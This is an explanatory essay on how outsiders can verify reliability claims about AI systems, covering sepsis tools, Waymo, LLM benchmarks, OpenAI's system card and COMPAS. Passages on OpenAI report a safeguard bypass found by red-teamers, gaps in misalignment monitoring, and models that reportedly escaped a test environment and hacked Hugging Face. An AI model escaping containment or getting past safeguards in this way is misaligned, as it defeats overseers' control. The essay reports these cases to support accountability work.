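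Systems that make decisions less often are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing time falls to about 1.3 years for a system that handles one input a day, if each trial takes a tenth of a second. A sepsis tool has some of this advantage because it can process stored records much faster than new patients arrive. But someone still has to establish whether each answer was right, which can take far longer than producing it.

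Engineers had hoped that other evidence would reduce the amount of testing needed. One method extrapolates from how a program's reliability improves as its developers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six versions. According to the trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

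Another method has separate teams write three versions of the program and uses the majority answer. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and their errors are independent, two will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, so different programmers get them wrong. In an example from Butler and Finelli, a tester could watch for 100 years, probably see no shared error, and still underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

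Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must more or less believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

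They found the usual sources of that belief weak. If a developer's methods have met the target in all *n* of its previous projects, a simple model that assumes no prior knowledge puts the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 11 in 12 after ten projects. A mathematical proof applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but they judged the gain far too small for the most demanding applications.

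Littlewood and Strigini's more practical suggestion was to design the wider system so that its software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable. For example, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability. A hospital does something similar if its nurses keep checking patients who have triggered no alert.

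*Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on* (2011) reported that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the automated check of whether answers were right. It also said that the original work had set no fixed numerical limit, contrary to what many readers had supposed, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. The paper rightly complained that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such records, an outsider can't say how much testing a proof should replace.

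### 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which a company has run trials on roughly the scale the formula requires. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, treats each mile as a trial. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

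That is the minimum, and it assumes the cars never kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that cars with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. Jones (2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post. Strigini agrees with the conclusion and notes that it assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same.

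Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's minimum. The company compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates and percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
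| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

The injury result is convincing because both numbers are large and far apart. With about 180 crashes, chance variation is roughly 15% either way, much smaller than the gap. The result for serious crashes is also convincing, even though there were only three, because that count is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine over this distance, far below 58.

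There are too few deaths for a reliable comparison. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 271 million miles, with about a 5% chance of having none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore barely distinguish Waymo from human drivers, and a single death would raise the minimum mileage needed to about 435 million. RAND's rate is also an imprecise benchmark because it covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it reports deaths only as part of broader categories.

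Outsiders can check much of this. The crash counts come from reports that the US road safety regulator requires, and Waymo publishes its mileage and data so that others can repeat the calculation. The human figures are less certain, because many people never report minor crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. It doesn't adjust the figure for airbag crashes, yet it finds the same 82% reduction there, so the adjustment probably doesn't explain the result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a separate analysis of about 50 million driverless miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS researchers judged 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes serious enough for a police report, and concluded that the cars crash less often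 than human drivers.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, so its figures measure the fleet's overall record and not specifically the current release. Pooling is hard to avoid, since dividing the miles among releases would leave too few crashes to compare. Waymo relies on a separate internal process to approve each new release.

### Thousands of questions, few independent trials

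Large language models, which generate text in response to a written prompt, are much faster to test than cars. A tester can put 3,000 questions to one in an afternoon. Meeting the four assumptions is the difficult part.

Many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, contain families of similar questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a benchmark that turns school mathematics problems into templates and varies the details. When a test drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and the usual 95% error bars contained the true score only about half the time.

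Statisticians estimate the loss with the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per family and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a family are. Here *m* was 10 and *ρ* about 0.74, which gives 7.7, so the 100 problems were equivalent to about 13 independent ones. If failures clustered as strongly in a reliability test, 2,995 questions in families of ten would count as about 390. That is enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.8%, but not below 0.1%. The loss varies a lot between benchmarks. In a set of programming tasks, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

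Repeating the same questions removes only some of the uncertainty in a test result. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can pass a question once and fail it the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from having only some of the possible questions. Asking 300 questions ten times each reduces prediction noise but not data noise. The software paper *evalci* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Miller that error bars can become more than three times as wide once they account for repeated sampling of the same question.

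Prompt wording raises a similar issue, because a model may handle one phrasing of a request better than another. A test that puts every question into the same template covers only one of the many ways users might ask. To support a claim about real use, testers would also have to sample phrasings, ideally from the logs of actual users.

The amount of testing needed depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and summarised by the trade news site ExecutiveGov, distinguishes two measures. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" is estimated performance on the wider population of similar questions. A vendor can establish benchmark accuracy fairly precisely by running the benchmark several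 times. A hospital buying a model to summarise patients' notes needs to know its generalized accuracy, and the hospital's notes may not even belong to the population that the benchmark represents.

The usual 95% error bar can be misleading on small benchmarks. It is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, *s* is 1 and the error bar has zero width, yet by the zero-failure rule, 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend other standard intervals that behave better and take only a few lines of code, but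 these can't make up for a lack of questions. FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, has about 300 problems, so a perfect score would support only the claim that a model fails on fewer than about 1% of such problems.

Frequent updates make all these tests harder to keep current. Testers can save some effort by giving the old and new versions the same questions and comparing the results question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends this method because it can remove much of the data noise. The comparison may show that an update made the model worse, but it does not establish the new version's failure rate, and it requires continued access to the old version.

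Then someone has to grade the answers. Human experts are slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use another language model as the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats this judge like a medical test, with a sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and a specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). The share of answers it accepts can then be corrected:

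true accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time will appear right 69% of the time, and the formula turns the 69% back into 60%. Testers estimate the judge's two rates from a sample of answers that humans have also graded, so the final error bar must include the uncertainty from that sample. The rates can also differ from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against applying one correction to all models without justification, and adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

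The judge's errors matter more when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, a test of 2,995 answers will produce about 30 false failures, and humans will have to review each one. If it misses 30% of real failures, the tester needs about 4,280 answers with no recorded failure, instead of 2,995, to support the 0.1% claim. To make that adjustment, the tester has to know the judge's miss rate, which requires humans to grade real failures. If a model fails once in 1,000 answers, they would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen answers to collect 100 failures. Testers can save time by writing wrong answers themselves, but those may be easier for the judge to spot than the model's own mistakes.

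## What can outsiders verify from published documents?

A hospital that can't run thousands of trials will probably start by reading what the vendor has published about its own tests. AI developers write several kinds of document about their systems, and some give a reader much more to check than others.

| Document | Contents | What the hospital could check for the sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | How people collected, labelled and cleaned a dataset, and what it leaves out | Whether the training patients resembled its own |
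| Model card | A short summary of one model's intended use, training data, test scores and limits | Whether the vendor recommends the tool for its kind of ward, and which scores the vendor stands by |
| System card | A longer report on a whole product, including safety tests and the safeguards around the model | Which risks the vendor tested for, and which it skipped |
| Technical file | Design, testing and risk records that a manufacturer keeps for regulators | Usually nothing, because only the authorities can demand it |
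| Event log | An automatic, time-stamped record of what the system did | When each alert went out, if the hospital holds the log |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use | Whether the conclusion follows, and which assumptions it needs |

Only the log records events as they happen. People, usually the developer's staff, write the other five, so each is at best an accurate report of evidence kept elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires technical files and automatic logs for high-risk systems, but providers don't have to publish either.

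A safety case requires the most from its writer, who has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes similar internal documents called "Safeguards Reports", which cover how the company designs its safeguards and verifies that they work. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews these reports before recommending whether to release a model, and the public gets a summary.

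### Following one figure back to its source

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, could also carry out cyberattacks. The model scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a public set of 40 challenges that require finding and exploiting real security flaws in web applications. To check that score, an outsider needs the test data, the version of the model, the method and the raw results.

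Anyone can obtain the test data, but OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems, and it doesn't name the six it left out. The model's score on the full set could be anywhere from about 76% to 92%, depending on how it would have done on those six. OpenAI is clearer about its method, stating that the model made three attempts at each challenge without a description of the flaw or access to the application's source code.

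It is harder to check which model version was tested. According to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a long review on the forum LessWrong, outsiders could at first use the model only inside OpenAI's own coding product. OpenAI's monitoring system sends some high-risk requests there to a less capable model, so anyone repeating a test might unknowingly measure the wrong one. In OpenAI's own tests of its safeguards, people playing the attacker spent 3,526 hours, but they worked with earlier models. OpenAI thinks using the newer model would probably not change the results much.

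OpenAI gives one percentage for 102 attempts and doesn't publish the result of each attempt. The previous model scored 87%, a difference of about three attempts. OpenAI treats this difference as a possible sign of greater consistency. With the individual results, a reader could test whether the difference was more than luck.

Cyber Range, OpenAI's in-house simulation of attacks on computer networks, has the opposite problem. The new model solved 12 of its 15 scenarios, and outsiders can't run them to check. But OpenAI published each model's results by scenario, so anyone can redo the sums and find a mistake. The text says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve a scenario named Leaked Token. In the table, that model fails the scenario and GPT-5.2-Codex passes it, and only the table matches the overall scores of 60% and 53%. Another model's score of 47% counts four scenarios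 with no result as failures; it passed 64% of the scenarios that have a result. These details don't affect the new model's score, but readers couldn't have found them if OpenAI had published only an overall percentage for each model.

OpenAI says it counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries, so a model that succeeds on only 5% of tries still has a 56% chance of passing.

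Irregular, a security company, tested a near-final version of the model on its own multi-stage attack scenarios, and OpenAI reports that the model solved none. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* lists the same scenarios among its tests, so a reader can at least confirm from a second source that Irregular ran them.

### Who has to prove what

How a reader interprets a gap in a document depends on who has the burden of proof. A missing result protects the developer if outsiders must prove that the product is faulty, but counts against the developer if the developer must prove that it works.

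*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) is part of an accountability report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NTIA argues that those who release AI systems should be "responsible for proving that those systems perform as claimed" throughout each system's life. The EU, by contrast, presumes that providers that follow a harmonised standard meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

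NTIA also quotes three advocacy groups that would make companies prove that their products are not harmful. This demands much more than having companies prove their own claims, and it would need a threshold for how rare a harm has to be for a product to count as not harmful.

NTIA discusses two ways to put the burden into practice. An independent body could certify systems whose developers volunteer, or the government could require certification before release, which amounts to a licence. NTIA considered it impractical to certify every AI system. Several organisations that commented, including OpenAI, supported licences for the most capable models. Others warned that licensing would build a "regulatory moat" around established companies, or delay even fixes to errors in products already on sale.

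The worry about competition is reasonable, because a blinded chart review is a minor expense for a large vendor but a serious one for a start-up. It is a weaker objection to the basic principle, since a small vendor that can't support a claim of "90% accurate" can leave it out of its brochure.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models underlying many other products. Companies could earn a point for adequate disclosure on each of 100 indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, partly with AI agents whose findings they reviewed by hand.

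The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies. Six companies lost points between those two editions, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, though the new indicators may explain some of the losses. The decline in disclosure is clearer at AI21 Labs, which reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

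In Wan and colleagues' index, the most useful indicators for verification give separate points for publishing the results of risk tests and for publishing the code and prompts that would let someone else run them. Companies tended to publish results but often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how many of the answers were already in a model's training data. The index also measures disclosure, not accuracy, so a company can earn a point for publishing a wrong figure.

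Disclosure is also patchy on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 98,000 models there. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, and the study counted how often each field had an entry:

| Field | Share of models with an entry |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
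| Training datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% (19 models) |

No model had an entry for intended use. This probably reflects how the study extracted its data, because other researchers found more information when they examined individual cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that roughly 60% covered unsuitable uses and over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Only about 20% had any information on how to interpret the model's workings.

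A complete model card isn't strong evidence of a good model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the cards of 500 models with the models' performance and found only a weak link between the two.

### Grading promises from public text

Outsiders can learn even less about conduct from documents, because a company can keep a promise without publishing evidence that it did. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on matters such as safety testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They then searched each of the 16 signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator.

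The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its commitment. Companies may have neglected security, or they may have kept their measures secret to protect them. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so they had few model weights to protect. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. High scores also call for caution because they rely on what companies wrote about themselves.

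Some of the promises were also too vague to grade with confidence. For example, one indicator was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and suggest that signatories report on their actions after six months. A company that published nothing would then at least be violating its duty to report.

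### One clause, two readings

A dispute in 2026 concerned a more specific promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards that the company requires once a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, these include safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, so the clause protects OpenAI from its own model while staff are using it.

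The neighbouring column of the same table, which describes the risks, mentions models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The column of required safeguards does not include the autonomy condition.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Within days of its release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place and had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which this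 one had not shown. It had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify it.

| Question | Type | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat the model as High for cybersecurity? | Fact | Both sides agree that it did |
| Did it have adequate misalignment safeguards for internal use? | Fact | OpenAI wrote that its monitoring fell short of what a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would need |
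| Does the clause cover models without long-range autonomy? | Meaning | The framework's text, which each side reads differently |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Fact | OpenAI had no robust test and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement |
| If nobody can tell, does the clause apply? | Meaning | OpenAI took the cautious view of doubt about cybersecurity but not of doubt about autonomy |

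The Midas Project's reading of the clause is more natural, since a drafter who wanted a condition could have put it next to the safeguard. But OpenAI's reading has some basis, because autonomy is part of the only risk in that row that concerns the model's own behaviour, and another table in the framework links a misalignment report to long-range autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, interprets the clause as the Midas Project later did, but qualifies this with "probably". The post is useful evidence because it predates the dispute by ten months.

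The critics' argument about uncertainty is stronger. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High for cybersecurity but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. The LessWrong review of the model argues that OpenAI should have applied the same rule to autonomy, which it could not rule out either. If so, the safeguards were necessary even on OpenAI's own reading of the disputed clause. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This part of the dispute is about the burden of proof, so studying the clause further would not settle it.

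*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* also concedes that OpenAI was in trouble partly because it had made a good promise and had been honest about not meeting it. A developer with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse, which gives every developer a reason to keep its framework vague.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as its framework under the California law. The risk process in that document covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" those it uses internally, so an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken it.

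The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder asking where the safeguards were now, since these models had reportedly worked on their own for days. The incident is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but OpenAI can no longer use its earlier excuse for the newer models. Critics also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", wording that the founder acknowledged was open to dispute.

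OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then disclosed that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In February, OpenAI had described monitoring "all internal Codex usage using standard scaffolds", meaning the usual software around the model, but few readers could have worked out from that phrase how much activity it left out.

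### What developers can reasonably keep private

OpenAI has good reasons for withholding some information. It left details out of the public summary of its Safeguards Report because they could help attackers. It also keeps one set of biology questions unpublished so that models can't learn the answers in training. Publishing those questions would make the test easier to repeat, but its results would be less useful.

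Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public documents alone can't support well-founded trust in the most capable systems. Many important details are legitimately confidential, and others mean little without expert judgement. Public information also rarely shows exactly how a test was run, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

One result in the system card takes an expert to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours looking for a way past the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex. It found a single message that worked on 78% of the forbidden requests in a test set, given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it also monitors accounts and can ban users. The LessWrong reviewer took the same figure as a sign that OpenAI was far behind. A hospital manager could not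 choose between these judgments without knowing how often the monitoring catches users who get past the safeguards in practice.

Brundage and colleagues favour the same remedy as the 2020 report on verifiable claims, which is to give independent auditors access to the confidential material. But not every gap is justified by confidentiality. Wang and colleagues believe that companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. For instance, OpenAI could have stated in April 2025 whether its clause depended on autonomy without revealing anything useful to attackers.

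## What have outsiders found without the developer's help?

Some outsiders have tested AI products without the developer's help, using a customer's files, public records or an ordinary account. The best-known of these tests found serious problems and led to arguments about what the results meant.

### A hospital tests its supplier

The sepsis tool in the earlier examples is imaginary, but Epic Systems sells a real one. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's record-keeping software, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted its sepsis model. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

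Epic had reported an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The Michigan researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and measured an AUC of 0.63. When they set the alarm threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

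The two AUC figures differ largely because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one public health agencies use, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

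Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alarm threshold, suitable for a rapid response team but not for ordinary doctors and nurses. This is a weak answer because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have made the model miss even more cases. Jercich also reports, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range.

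Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The Michigan researchers had used the same 183 patients, who had not received antibiotics in time, to show how little the model added to normal care. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics. That leaves about 680 whom neither the model nor the staff caught in time. The model therefore flagged roughly a fifth of the patients who most needed an alert, and it issued about 38 alerts for every such patient it found.

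The researchers could do this without Epic's help because their hospital had a licence for the model and had both the model's scores and the patients' charts. A customer's test is strictly a second-party check, but Michigan published a result that reflected badly on its own purchase. One hospital's records could not show how well the model worked elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers had measured AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

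Epic released a new model in 2022 that uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic says in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, that it began work on the model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and outsiders can't tell how much the study's criticism influenced the rest of that work.

### The new model in 2026

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the replacement on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic's own figure for the new model was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside check broadly supported the vendor. The result is more credible because Wong and Singh, who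 had criticised the first model, also worked on this study. Readers will have trouble looking up Epic's figure, though, because the paper's source for it is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic.

Even with a good AUC, the model produced many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, this rule removed 30% of sepsis cases from the test. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

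Staff could see the new model's alerts during the study, which may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to decide who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, so a large effect is unlikely.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, they ran Epic's new model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and compared its scores with three established definitions of sepsis.

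| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model and the patients were the same each time. If a contract required an AUC of at least 0.90 "for sepsis", the model would pass under SEP-1 and fail under the other two definitions. A vendor who could choose the definition after seeing the results would have a good chance of passing.

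Neither study was designed to test whether the alerts save lives. A product can also stay in use after bad results. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, by Epic's count.

### Two sets of correct figures

COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica tested it in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Outside tests of such tools were rare. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* cites a 2013 review of 19 American risk assessment methods, which found that most had been examined in only one or two US studies, often by their own developers.

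Florida's open-records laws made the test possible. ProPublica asked the sheriff's office for its COMPAS scores and received data on 18,610 people. The reporters kept the 11,757 whom officials had scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records from the county clerk's website. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending because, according to Northpointe's guide, the score predicted this.

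The reporters first checked how well COMPAS ranked defendants by risk. Its risk categories put pairs of defendants in the right order 63.6% of the time, compared with 68% in Northpointe's own study. Both results fell below the 70% that Northpointe had cited as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy.

The dispute was about race. ProPublica treated any score above "low" as a higher-risk rating and counted the errors for the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. The figures for Black and white defendants were:

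| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk ratings among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk ratings among those who did reoffend | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffenders among those with a higher-risk rating | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe relied on the third, where a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups. After analysing ProPublica's data, the company "unequivocally" rejected the finding of bias (*Response to ProPublica*, now on the website of its successor brand, equivant). It argued that the gap in errors was a natural result of applying unbiased scoring to groups with different distributions of scores.

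Both could be right. Suppose a tool rates two groups of 100 people, and more people in group A reoffend than in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Reoffenders among those with a high-risk rating | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Low-risk ratings among those who reoffend | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| High-risk ratings among those who don't reoffend | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

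In both groups, a high-risk rating is right 60% of the time, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders. But 40% of the people in group A who would never reoffend get a high-risk rating, compared with 10% in group B. To lower group A's rate to 10%, the tool could give high-risk ratings to only five of the group's 50 non-reoffenders. If it still caught 30 reoffenders, a high-risk rating would be right 86% of the time in group A (30 of 35) but only 60% of the time in group B, so the ratings would no longer be equal in Northpointe's sense.

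Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is general. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *PPV* the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, *FNR* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and *FPR* the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Then

*FPR* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *PPV*) / *PPV*] × (1 − *FNR*).

If a risk tool has the same positive predictive value for two groups with different reoffending rates, its false negative rate and false positive rate can't both be equal across the groups, unless it never raises a false alarm. In ProPublica's data, the reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

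The mathematics supports Northpointe's point that unequal error rates don't by themselves prove that the scoring is faulty, but it gives no reason to prefer Northpointe's kind of fairness. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. Someone who stays in jail because of a wrong rating has little reason to care that the ratings are equally reliable across groups.

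An outsider could verify either kind of fairness if a standard specified it, but no amount of data would settle whether COMPAS met a standard requiring only that the tool "shall be fair". COMPAS would pass a standard that let the share of higher-risk ratings that prove right differ between groups by no more than five percentage points, because the shares are 63% and 59%. It would fail if the same limit applied to the share of non-reoffenders who get a higher-risk rating, because those shares are 45% and 23%.

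The two measures are easy to confuse. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica itself described the 45% as a share of the Black defendants with higher-risk ratings, but it is a share of the Black defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants with higher-risk ratings, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the comparison goes the other way on the measure the reply described.

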